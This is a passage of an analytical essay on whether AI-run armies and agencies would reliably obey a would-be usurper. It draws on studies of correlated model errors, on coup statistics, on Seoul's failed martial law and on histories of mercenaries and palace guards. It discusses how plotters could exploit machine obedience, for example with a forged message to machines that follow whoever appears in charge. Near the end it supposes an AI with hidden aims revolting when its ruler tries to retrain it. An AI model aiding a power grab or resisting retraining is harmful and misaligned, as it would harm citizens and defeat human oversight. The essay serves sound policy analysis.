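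People don't decide independently either. In Baker and colleagues' model, a coup succeeds if the share of people who join at least equals the regime's strength, and each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. In the limiting case where everyone can see very precisely how strong the regime is, either everyone joins or nobody does. But a commander can influence what soldiers expect of one another, for instance by announcing that the coup has already won, while an announcement can't fix a flaw in the software that all the robots run.

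### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model share its training and therefore its flaws, but their output varies a little because language models generate words partly at random.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this randomness affects refusal. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. On 72–82% of the requests, depending on the model, the model made the same decision all 20 times, whether to refuse, comply or help in part. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused about 79% of the time. If each answer had been an independent draw with that chance of refusal, it would have refused all 20 times on only about one request in a hundred. The decision depended mostly on the request, and copies that all receive the same order are in much the same position as a model given the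 same request repeatedly.

Larsen was concerned about the remaining requests, where a single test can mislead. The models were least consistent when it was unclear whether a request was harmful, and copyright was the main example. A usurper's orders might be similarly unclear, especially if they came with a legal opinion, and then some machines in a force of identical ones could obey while others refused.

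Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, turned this kind of similarity into a number. They had copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and calculated how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one copy's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. For *N* agents with correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent agents is

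*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

The correlation was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula caps the equivalent number of independent forecasters at 1/*ρ*, or about 1.43. Accuracy stayed flat when the team increased the number of agents from 5 to 40.

A simple model applies this correlation to the robots. Suppose that on some occasions a shared cause makes all 100 succeed or fail together, and that on the others they act independently. The correlation between any two robots then equals the fraction of occasions with a shared cause. At 0.70, the chance that at least 60 robots succeed is 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 99%, or about 79%. This is closer to the 70% chance when failures are fully shared than to the 99% chance when they are independent. The correlation comes from quiz questions and may be quite different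 for military orders, so the 79% is also an illustration.

Buying from several companies should help, and in Begin and colleagues' tests it did to some extent. Across four families of models, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With a correlation of 0.40, the ruler would get 60 robots about 87% of the time. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Training models to give the answers people prefer raised it, so a ruler who wants agreeable machines could end up with ones that are more likely to fail together.

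Other studies find that models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typical of human forecasters.

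Voting does little to correct errors of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but the vote still got some of these wrong because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

The best evidence for redundancy comes from software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs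 contained the same geometry mistake. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

That improvement was uneven because redundancy protected well against a single bad program but hardly at all against mistakes that several programs shared. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the average for single programs, and any two good programs can outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times because at least two of their members failed on the same cases.

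These studies cover wrong answers, wrong forecasts and bugs, but nobody has measured how often a fleet of machines would disobey together. If an aircraft manufacturer can't show that a set of failures are independent, they count as a single failure under FAA guidance, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. By that standard, the machines in an army that runs on one model don't count as backups for one another.

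### Five questions about a task

A task's error tolerance is how many and what kinds of mistakes it can contain and still serve its purpose. The answers to five questions largely determine it.

1. Can the task be retried? A second attempt turned 36% into 95% in the chain of 20 steps, but only because nothing stood in its way.
2. Can someone check the result? Another copy of the same model is a poor checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a security flaw which a model tends not to write is also one that it tends not to detect or test for, so there may be whole classes of flaw that nobody looks for.
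3. Can the harm be undone? A wrongly stopped pension can be repaid, but a death is final.
4. How long does the task run? More steps mean more chances to fail, and even a small yearly risk adds up for a ruler who hopes to stay in power for decades.
5. Does an opponent adapt? Someone who is trying to make the task fail will look for the errors that matter most and cause them again.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) includes a small experiment that shows how an opponent could undermine a check. AI agents had to repair a fault in a software system and report whether they had succeeded. On the ordinary task, the agents fixed the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. When an outside process restored the fault about once a second, in 11 of 17 runs the agent reported a repair that hadn't lasted. In each of those 11 runs, the agent had tested its work, and the test had passed because it ran before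 the fault returned. The process ran on a timer, but a human opponent could choose when to restore the fault.

The table applies the five questions to six kinds of work that a would-be ruler might give to AI. The entries are judgments about typical cases, not measurements.

| Task | Can it be retried? | Can the result be checked? | Can harm be undone? | How long does it run? | Does an opponent adapt? | Error tolerance |
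|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Usually | False alarms can, missed people mostly can't | Often, unless someone acts on the error | For years, in short tasks | Yes, but often slowly | High |
| Propaganda | Yes | Reach can, changes of belief are harder | Partly | For years, in short tasks | Yes | High |
| Administration | Usually | Yes, through audits and complaints | Usually, at a cost | For years, in routine cases | Somewhat, through fraud and evasion | High for scattered errors |
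| Cyber operations | Until the target notices | Often | Not once exposed | Hours to months | Yes, after detection | Medium |
| Crowd control | Rarely | Yes, but often too late | Not if people die | Minutes to days | Yes, at once | Low |
| Strategic planning | Rarely | Only when events unfold | Rarely | Months to years | Yes | Low |

Surveillance, propaganda and administration tolerate errors, but only if the errors are scattered. Each consists of many small cases, and a mistake in one usually doesn't affect the others. A tax office can survive a clerk who gets one file in 50 wrong, and probably also a model that does so at random. If the model makes the same mistake in every file from one province, the overall error rate could still be one in 50, but the office would have to deal with anger across the province.

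Crowd control and strategic planning are both intolerant of errors, for different reasons. If a robot fires on a peaceful crowd, everyone can see the error at once, but nobody can reverse it. A bad strategy may be reversible for months, but the ruler may not recognize it as bad until it is too late to change. Better checking would therefore help with strategy but do little for crowd control, where the ruler needs the robots to make fewer errors.

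The answers also depend on when the ruler needs the work. In an ordinary year, a surveillance system that loses track of a general for a day can find the general again the next morning. On the night of a coup, there may be no time to correct the same error, so surveillance becomes one more step that has to succeed the first time.

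## How often soldiers obey or defect in coups and uprisings

During a coup, a would-be ruler depends mostly on soldiers, who sometimes change sides. If coups have often succeeded with unreliable soldiers, they might also succeed with unreliable machines. Nobody knows how often soldiers obey unlawful orders. Scholars have instead counted coups and mass campaigns and recorded how they ended, but these counts are weaker evidence about individual obedience than they seem.

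### Why half of all coup attempts succeed

Most researchers use the list of coup attempts that Powell and Thyne compiled in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They counted illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts they found, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* gives a later tally of 245 successes in 491 attempts (49.9%). The numbers will change again because in August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions.

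Other researchers use different definitions and still find that about half of coup attempts succeed. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days, and found 229 successes in 477 attempts by military officers, or 48%. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which goes back to 1945, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41%.

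The 50% success rate does not measure soldiers' reliability. A coup requires them to disobey one superior and obey another, so a failed coup may mean that the troops were very reliable from the government's point of view. Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects their balance of risk and reward and is weak evidence about the regimes they attack. Under the break-even formula in the previous section, a rate near one half would mean that plotters typically lose about as much from failure as they gain from success.

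This would explain a pattern that Baker and colleagues point out, in which coup attempts have become rarer over the decades but the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. It also implies that if obedient AI improved every plotter's prospects, plotters might try more often, and the number of successful coups could rise while the success rate stayed near one half.

Powell and Thyne removed 52 executive coups, in which the person seizing extra power already held the top office, so their success rate for coups doesn't apply to a president who dismantles the constitution.

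### Why insiders do better than outsiders

In the 2014 book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Singh sorted them by the rank of their leaders, with generals at the top, the majors and colonels who command fighting units in the middle, and captains, sergeants and enlisted soldiers at the bottom. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarizes Singh's finding that higher-ranking ringleaders had a better chance of success.

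Albrecht and colleagues found a large gap in success rates when they sorted plotters by political position instead. Officers who already belonged to the ruling elite, such as defense ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers. Gamal Abdel Nasser counted as an outsider when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, even though a general took part. Two years later he counted as an insider because he sat on the junta, although he was still a colonel.

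Colonels do worse in coups than one might expect if coups were battles, since a colonel has troops close at hand and a defense minister does not. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, objects that higher rank may simply bring more firepower. A general does command more firepower on paper, but can use it only if people several levels down decide to obey.

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. An officer who hears that a coup has begun doesn't want to fight comrades, and wants even less to end up on the losing side, so the officer tries to predict who will win. That depends on what the other officers do, and they are all trying to predict the same thing. Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed mostly said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They talked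 about self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

A minority can win even when most of the army privately prefers the government, if officers believe that the others have joined the coup. Each officer who believes this will stand aside, which makes the belief self-fulfilling. This also explains why successful coups tend to involve little violence. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters use more violence when their position is weaker.

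Baker and colleagues model how large a minority has to be. An officer gains *b* by joining a coup that succeeds and loses *k* by joining one that fails, and *θ* is the share of officers who must join for the coup to succeed. The regime falls whatever officers do if *θ* is zero or below, and survives even if they all join if *θ* is above 1. In between, an officer will join if the chance of success is at least the break-even value, *k*/(*b* + *k*).

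Each officer has only a slightly blurred impression of *θ*. When the blur is very small, an officer who is exactly undecided can't tell whether most colleagues are a little more confident or a little less, and should treat every level of participation as equally likely. The chance that participation reaches *θ* is then 1 − *θ*. Setting this equal to *k*/(*b* + *k*) gives the tipping point:

*θ*\* = *b* / (*b* + *k*).

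Whether a coup succeeds depends on the share of officers it needs and on what each officer would gain from success or lose from failure. If the gain equals the loss, a coup succeeds whenever half the officers would be enough. If the loss is three times the gain, it succeeds only when a quarter would be enough. Harsher punishment for failed plotters therefore protects a regime even if it changes no one's opinion of the regime.

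Real people don't follow the model closely. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave it only limited support. They also cite others in which a simpler account, where people think just a few steps ahead about what others will do, often fitted better.

### Expectations are not easy to manufacture

Orbach accepts the core of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out where expectations come from. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army was with them. But everyone involved, even the conspirators, assumed that German soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he lived, so the assurances lost credibility once the radio announced that he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals were wavering and leaning toward the young officers who had occupied the center of the city, until the emperor told the army to put the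 revolt down. Few soldiers would defy an emperor they thought divine, whatever they had heard about who was winning.

More recent failures raise the same doubt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a national broadcaster, but the president reached the public by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Benin in December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed the president. Loyal forces regained control the same day with Nigerian air support, according to International IDEA's *Benin* (2025). The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh treats as a near success. It collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

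These cases limit the theory but don't refute it. Officers often join the likely winner, but their view of who is likely to win depends partly on what they think other soldiers believe in. Davidson similarly argued on AXRP that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. Each would therefore expect a coup to fail, which helps prevent one.

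### Would a loyal tenth of the machines be enough?

Davidson uses Singh's theory to explain how a tenth of a human army can win. Davidson seems to make the same argument about robots, suggesting that a loyal tenth might be enough because the other 90% would "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

Most of the human officers and most of the machines stand aside, but for different reasons. The officers act on what they believe about the coup's chances, so the plotters have to convince them that it has already won and keep them convinced until the government gives up. The machines follow a rule, so they stand aside without any report that the coup has won, and they continue to do so even if they receive reports that it is failing.

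The rule also has to work almost everywhere. Suppose a force has 1,000 robots and 100 of them obey the plotter. If the other 900 halt, the plotter has the only active robots. But if more than 100 of those 900 keep following the lawful government, the government has the larger active force. The plotter can get by with very few loyal machines only if nearly all the rest reliably halt in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed. So the claim shifts much of the required reliability to machines the plotter doesn't control, without really lowering the total.

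Machines on opposite sides also wouldn't necessarily hold back from fighting. Singh argues that coups are not like battles because soldiers of the same army don't want to kill one another or wreck the country they hope to run. Robots lack this reluctance unless someone builds it in. Numbers, weapons and position could therefore matter more than they do in a human coup if two groups of robots received conflicting orders.

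Whether the majority could switch to the plotter's side depends on its design. Machines that always obey the lawful chain of command would ignore an announcement of victory, and the tenth loyal to the plotter would lose unless the plotter already ranked high in that chain. Machines that obey whoever appears to be in charge could all switch at once, and a single forged message might be enough. Machines that can safely ask one another which orders they are following would be very hard to bluff. Human officers are easier to bluff because asking around about support for a coup is dangerous.

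In the near future, armies will contain both people and machines, and the people will still have to guess which side will win. A few hundred robots moving in unison might persuade human officers that the outcome is already decided, even if the robots could not have defeated them. Davidson's figure is most plausible in that setting, because the robots would have the same effect that Davidson and colleagues attribute to the few battalions that have sometimes been enough in the past. For a fully automated army, the claim depends on how the army is designed, and a government that sees the danger could design it differently.

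### When security forces abandon a regime

Coups involve small groups, so they reveal little about how soldiers respond to large crowds. The best-known evidence on crowds comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

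Defection by the security forces is very strongly associated with success. In a 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. A number that large only makes sense as an odds ratio, which would mean that a campaign with a 30% chance of success without defection would have about a 95% chance with it.

It is much harder to say how much of this the defections caused. If soldiers abandon a government they expect to fall, as Singh's theory predicts, then some defections happen because the campaign is already likely to succeed. A very large campaign may also win over soldiers and, separately, make the country ungovernable. And historians look harder for defections when a regime has collapsed than when it has survived. A later version of the data records campaigns year by year, which helps to establish what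 came first, but soldiers can change sides too quickly for yearly records to show the order of events.

Nonviolent campaigns have also been succeeding less often. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, and gave their smaller size as one reason. Smaller crowds would give soldiers less reason to think that the regime will fall.

An uprising can succeed in removing a leader because soldiers defect, yet still end in a military takeover. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that a mass uprising in Madagascar in 2025 led an elite army unit to oust the president. The unit then installed a colonel as leader. Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that coups set off by popular uprisings are less likely than other coups to lead to democracy.

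The main limitation in comparing these datasets with machines is that they record whether security forces defected during a campaign, not what share of soldiers refused an order. A regime can lose a crucial regiment but keep the rest of the army, or it can formally keep every regiment while soldiers choose not to act against its opponents.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's failed martial law is unusually informative because commanders later testified about individual orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. But the constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's members end martial law, so Yoon needed troops to stop them from voting. His attempted executive coup therefore depended on troops as heavily as a military coup does.

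| Order | What the forces did | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Close off the Assembly | Police blocked the gates | Police let some people in, and members climbed the fence |
| Send special forces to the Assembly | Soldiers landed by helicopter, broke windows and entered the building | Officers who controlled Seoul's airspace withheld clearance, which delayed the helicopters. Assembly staff then blocked corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers |
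| Break down the doors and drag out the members | Nobody carried this out | The special forces commander did not force the chamber. A colonel in the capital's defense command told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way |
| Detain leading politicians | The counterintelligence command sent out teams | The teams arrested nobody, and a senior intelligence official did not help to find the people on the list |
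| Secure the election commission's servers | One group of soldiers entered an office and photographed servers | Military lawyers objected, and some counterintelligence teams waited nearby or stopped on the way |

At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had got into the National Assembly voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later, and nobody died. Crowds had gathered at once, and OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time* (2026) reports that the protests later grew to a million people.

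The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on April 4, 2025. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag out the members, but the court found that he had. It also said that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. In February 2026 a Seoul district court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

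The troops obeyed more readily when an order resembled their ordinary work. Special forces practice flying to a building and entering it, and they did both, but they stalled when the next step was to seize elected politicians. Some of this was refusal, as when the colonel held back reinforcements. The teams that dawdled on their way to the election commission were closer to shirking, since they could still claim to be following orders.

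Small delays were enough to defeat the plan because Yoon's forces had only about two and a half hours to stop a vote. Any one of several holdups might have made them too late. Most of the soldiers never had to defy anyone openly. A ruler with years to act could have replaced the reluctant commanders and tried again, but Yoon had no time to do so before the 1 a.m. vote.

### Moscow and Iran

Unlike Yoon, the leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow had the support of all the high-level officers in the armed forces, according to The Strategy Bridge. Coups by insiders succeed about three times in four, by Albrecht and colleagues' figures. This one deposed the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, for three days and then collapsed, so Powell and Thyne treat it as a failure.

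Orbach relates Singh's account of why the coup failed. The plotters had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance from the parliament building. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey an order to attack the parliament, and called the attack off at the last moment.

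In Seoul the leader gave the decisive order and subordinates failed to carry it out, whereas in Moscow the leaders were too unsure of their troops to go through with storming the building. The soldiers might have obeyed, but the plotters' doubts were enough to end the coup. A ruler's doubts about an AI might also be enough to stop a power grab, whether or not the AI would have obeyed.

Iran shows that security forces can also fire on their own people and keep a regime in power. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people. The regime also used foreign Shia militias. Rulers have often hired foreigners in the hope that they would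 be less likely to side with the crowd.

On Chenoweth and Stephan's evidence, protests of that size should have had a good chance of splitting the security forces, but enough of those forces obeyed for the regime to survive. The coordination theory suggests one reason: Iran's rulers were defending an order that had lasted 47 years, and a soldier who expected it to continue had good reason to obey. Yoon's soldiers had less reason, because martial law had begun that evening and might be over by morning. But the theory can be made to fit all three outcomes after the fact, so it is not much help in predicting the next one.

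### What "as reliable as a soldier" means

Soldiers obey routine orders very reliably, and armies could not function if they didn't. Troops in Seoul went where their commanders sent them even though the purpose was unlawful. Soldiers are less likely, on average, to obey an order to shoot fellow citizens, and their response is much harder to predict. It depends on who is in the crowd, who gives the order, and above all what each soldier thinks the others will do.

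An overall obedience rate would hide this difference. Suppose a soldier carries out 999 of 1,000 routine orders and has a 50% chance of obeying a single order to fire. The soldier's expected obedience rate over all 1,001 orders is 99.85%, but the regime's survival may depend on the order to fire.

The historical record probably makes soldiers look more willing to shoot than they are. A ruler who expects soldiers to refuse has good reason not to give the order, as in Moscow, and an order never given can't be recorded as disobeyed. Iran's rulers may have ordered their forces to fire because they had reason to expect obedience. Capozza sees the same selection effect in the success rate of coups.

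Refusals also spread, because when one unit holds back, others have less reason to believe that the operation will succeed. A soldier who would have obeyed an order may refuse it an hour later, after hearing that another unit has refused.

A military coup may never require soldiers to fire on people, an order they obey less reliably than an order to deploy. Most coups are bloodless, as Powell and Thyne note, and succeed because troops turn up and nobody resists them. Machines replacing those troops would have to go where they were sent and stay there, and people would have to believe that the machines might fire. Against a determined crowd, the machines would also have to fire when ordered and hold their fire otherwise, and there is no dependable estimate of how often even human soldiers do this.

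## Rulers who relied on mercenaries and guards they could not trust

Rulers who doubted that their own people would fight for them have often hired outsiders instead. Mercenaries and palace guards had a reputation for treachery even in antiquity, yet rulers kept employing them. Rulers rarely relied on the soldiers' good faith alone, though. They also used safeguards such as rival units and withheld pay, and some of these have no equivalent for AI. This history is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a would-be ruler could manage with AI that nobody fully trusts.

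### Machiavelli's case against mercenaries

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official, wrote *The Prince* in about 1513, after foreign armies had overrun Italy. In its twelfth chapter, he calls mercenaries "useless and dangerous". He argues that their small wage is not enough to make them willing to die, so they serve in peacetime but run away in war. An unskilled mercenary captain will lose the war, while a skilled one will want power for himself and may take it from his employer.

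Machiavelli's best example is Francesco Sforza, whom the Milanese hired to fight Venice after their duke died in 1447. Sforza defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448, then allied with them against Milan, and by 1450 he was duke of Milan.

Many mercenary captains never betrayed their employers, and Machiavelli had to explain why. John Hawkwood, an English captain, ended his career in Florence's service without betraying the city. Machiavelli replies that Hawkwood never won a great conquest, so nobody can know whether he would have stayed faithful after one. This argument is convenient because it can be used to dismiss any loyal captain as one who lacked the opportunity. But the doubt is reasonable, and it also applies to an AI that has passed every test but has never had a real chance to seize power.

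### What the payrolls show

Historians who studied the records found that mercenaries were less treacherous than their reputation. In *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure*, Caferro (2017) used Florence's military budgets to trace who served and for how long. Of the 40 mercenary captains in the army that faced Milan in 1351, 22 (55%) had worked for Florence before. In 1369, 67% of the city's 94 captains had already served it for at least four years. By 1376, 73% of its captains had served it before.

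Most of these men were on contracts of four to six months. Florence kept the contracts short so that officials could regularly dismiss poor soldiers, and it renewed the contracts of captains who did well. Foreign soldiers had to name a guarantor in case of fraud. Two days after each payday, officials inspected the troops and their equipment and took any fines out of the soldiers' wages.

Other employers moved to longer contracts. Brauer explains in *Private Military Companies from Renaissance Italy to Modern Day Afghanistan* that as reputations came to matter, cities wanted to keep good captains from signing with their enemies, and captains wanted to stay with cities that paid reliably. Contracts also offered bonuses for things an employer could observe, such as double pay for the first man over a city wall. Kennedy (2006) notes in *Rethinking the Role of the Condottieri on the Bloodless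 and Bloody Battlefields* that casualties could exceed 25%, which contradicts Machiavelli's claim that the captains only pretended to fight.

Employers also acted in bad faith. De Re Militari's *Mercenaries and their Masters*, a review of Michael Mallett's standard history, reports that soldiers were often paid late and that Florence was the least faithful employer among the major Italian states. Machiavelli may have been generalizing from Florence, the city that handled its mercenaries worst. Mallett blames Italy's conquest on its political divisions, not on the mercenaries.

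However, Caferro's percentages cover only the captains whom Florence was still employing. Anyone who had betrayed the city and left would be missing, so the percentages are not loyalty rates. Even long service did not rule out betrayal. Gottfried Roher, a German captain, worked for Florence without a break from 1334 and was still fighting for it against Milan in 1353, but a year later he joined a free company that extorted a large bribe from the city.

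### Why rulers hired men who robbed them

Leeson and Piano (2020), in *The golden age of mercenaries*, argue that rulers put up with mercenaries who plundered the countryside and deserted in battle because these foreigners had little interest in governing the place. Citizen soldiers defended their homes, but they had political opinions and might remove the ruler, as Florence's citizen militia did in 1250.

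In their model, a ruler chooses the share *c* of the army to fill with citizens. A share *g* of citizens supports the ruler, and the rest will attempt a coup if they are in the army. An army made up entirely of mercenaries would cost the ruler a share *v* of their wealth. The ruler wants to maximize the chance of staying in power multiplied by the share of wealth kept:

[1 − *c*(1 − *g*)] × [1 − *v*(1 − *c*)].

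Suppose mercenaries would take half of the ruler's wealth. If two thirds of citizens support the ruler, the best army consists entirely of citizens. If half do, the best army is half citizens and half mercenaries, and if only a fifth do, it is seven eighths mercenaries. The less popular the ruler is, the more theft and desertion it makes sense to tolerate.

The history of Venice and Florence fits this fairly well. Florence had repeated violent changes of government, and 98% of the cavalry it sent against Pisa in 1341 were mercenaries. Venice was stable and mostly used its own citizens, turning to mercenaries in the few periods when it faced plots or revolts. But this evidence is qualitative and comes from only two cities. At least for Florence, Caferro's payrolls also contradict Leeson and Piano's claim that captains rarely served the same employer twice in a row.

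Sforza was dangerous because he was no longer an outsider. He had married the late duke's daughter, which gave him a claim to Milan and a reason to want it, so he is not a clear exception to the rule that mercenaries don't want to govern.

The model implies that someone planning a power grab, who by definition has few supporters, therefore has the most to gain from replacing people with machines that have no politics, even if the machines waste money and make mistakes. This is a reason to accept machines that are incompetent or dishonest in petty ways, but not machines that might take power or hand it to someone else, which is the danger that the mercenaries were supposed to remove.

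### Guards who took power and guards who did not

The Praetorian Guard protected Rome's emperors and sometimes chose them. In March 193 it murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and Sulpicianus and Didius Julianus then bid for its support. Executed Today's *205* quotes Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, who describes soldiers carrying offers between the two candidates. Sulpicianus had reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier when Julianus jumped to 25,000. The guards chose Julianus, partly because they feared that Sulpicianus would avenge Pertinax.

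Julianus bought the throne from the Praetorian Guard without considering whether he could pay, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Praetorian Guard from Julianus to Severus* (2017). This made little difference, because he ruled only until June. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with an army from the Danube, and the guard was not strong enough to protect Julianus. Severus then replaced the guard with men from his own legions.

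The Mamluks went further and took the state for themselves. They were slave soldiers, mostly Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Egypt, bought them in large numbers in the 1240s because they had no families in Egypt and would owe everything to him. He died in 1249, during a French crusade. His Mamluks helped to defeat the crusaders early in 1250, but their loyalty to him did not pass to his son and heir, who had begun to promote his own followers over them. They killed the son weeks after the victory, and Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

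The Varangians, Scandinavian and later English warriors who guarded the Byzantine emperors from the late tenth century, also came from abroad, but none of them ever became emperor. They had no following in Constantinople and were far outnumbered by the native army, whereas the Mamluks were the best troops in Egypt's army. Foreign birth alone therefore doesn't explain why the Mamluks took power and the Varangians didn't. It also didn't guarantee obedience, since Varangians seem to have joined the city's revolt against the emperor Michael V in 1042.

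Some monarchies still recruit this way. Bahrain, which has a Sunni royal family and a mostly Shia population, has hired many of its police from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. These recruits helped put down the 2011 uprising, but Saudi and Emirati forces also arrived in support, so it is hard to say how much they mattered. In the same year, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to suppress internal revolts (Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*).

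Russia had a more alarming experience with Wagner, Yevgeny Prigozhin's private military company, which fought alongside the regular army in Ukraine and feuded with the army's leaders. In June 2023 the defense ministry told private military companies to sign contracts that would put them under its control. Prigozhin's men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column toward Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Few regular soldiers joined them or tried to stop them on the ground. Prigozhin called off the march within about a day, after the leader of Belarus brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

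Pertinax, the Egyptian heir and the Russian defense ministry all provoked armed men by trying to discipline or displace them. An AI that is indifferent to being replaced would remove this danger. But an AI with hidden aims would have the same motive to revolt as the Mamluks, and the danger would come when the ruler decided to retrain it.

Nobody can calculate a betrayal rate from cases like these, because the surviving records are biased. Writers recorded the auction of the Roman Empire because it was scandalous, and Weapons and Warfare advises some caution about Dio's theatrical account of it. A guard who served uneventfully for 30 years left little trace. Rulers who survived also left more records. Florence's government lasted long enough to keep an archive of its budgets, while a minor lord whose mercenaries betrayed him in his first month probably left no payroll. The first bias makes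 betrayal look more common than it was, the second makes it look less common, and there is no reason to think that they cancel out.

### When a strong guard is dangerous

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The usual view is that a serious threat makes coups more likely because the ruler must build a powerful army to meet it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this view fails to consider that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies.

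In their model, ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving loyally is worth *b*, and losing everything is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs *c*. The army has strength *s*, the ruler's own defenses have strength 1, and the outside threat, which can be foreign or domestic, has strength *T*. The army beats the ruler's defenses with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the outside threat with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). It has to face the threat whether or not there is a coup, so a coup is worthwhile only if

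[*s*/(*s* + *T*)] × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − *b*] > *c*.

If an army has strength 4, *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.30, a coup would succeed 80% of the time. When the outside threat has strength 1, the left side is 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44, which is more than 0.30, so the general attempts a coup. When the threat has strength 4, the left side falls to 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, and the general stays loyal.

A ruler who knows how large the threat is can therefore avoid a coup. If the threat is weak, cutting the army's strength to about 2.2 is enough. The ruler is in danger when the general knows more about the threat. A ruler who expects a strong enemy and builds a strong army will face a coup if the enemy turns out to be weak. One who expects a weak enemy and keeps the army at 2.2 is safe from the general, but would beat the strong enemy only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for the larger army.

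The Mamluks fit the model, since they fought for the dynasty while the crusaders were in Egypt and turned on it after winning. One well-chosen case is weak evidence, but other studies have found that coups are less likely during wars. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge other explanations, for example that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to stage a coup.

They also reject Machiavelli's choice between able traitors and loyal fools. In their model, the ruler should always appoint the most competent general available and control the danger by limiting the general's resources, because a fool wastes whatever the ruler provides. By the same reasoning, a ruler who distrusts a capable AI would do better to give it fewer weapons than to buy a less capable model.

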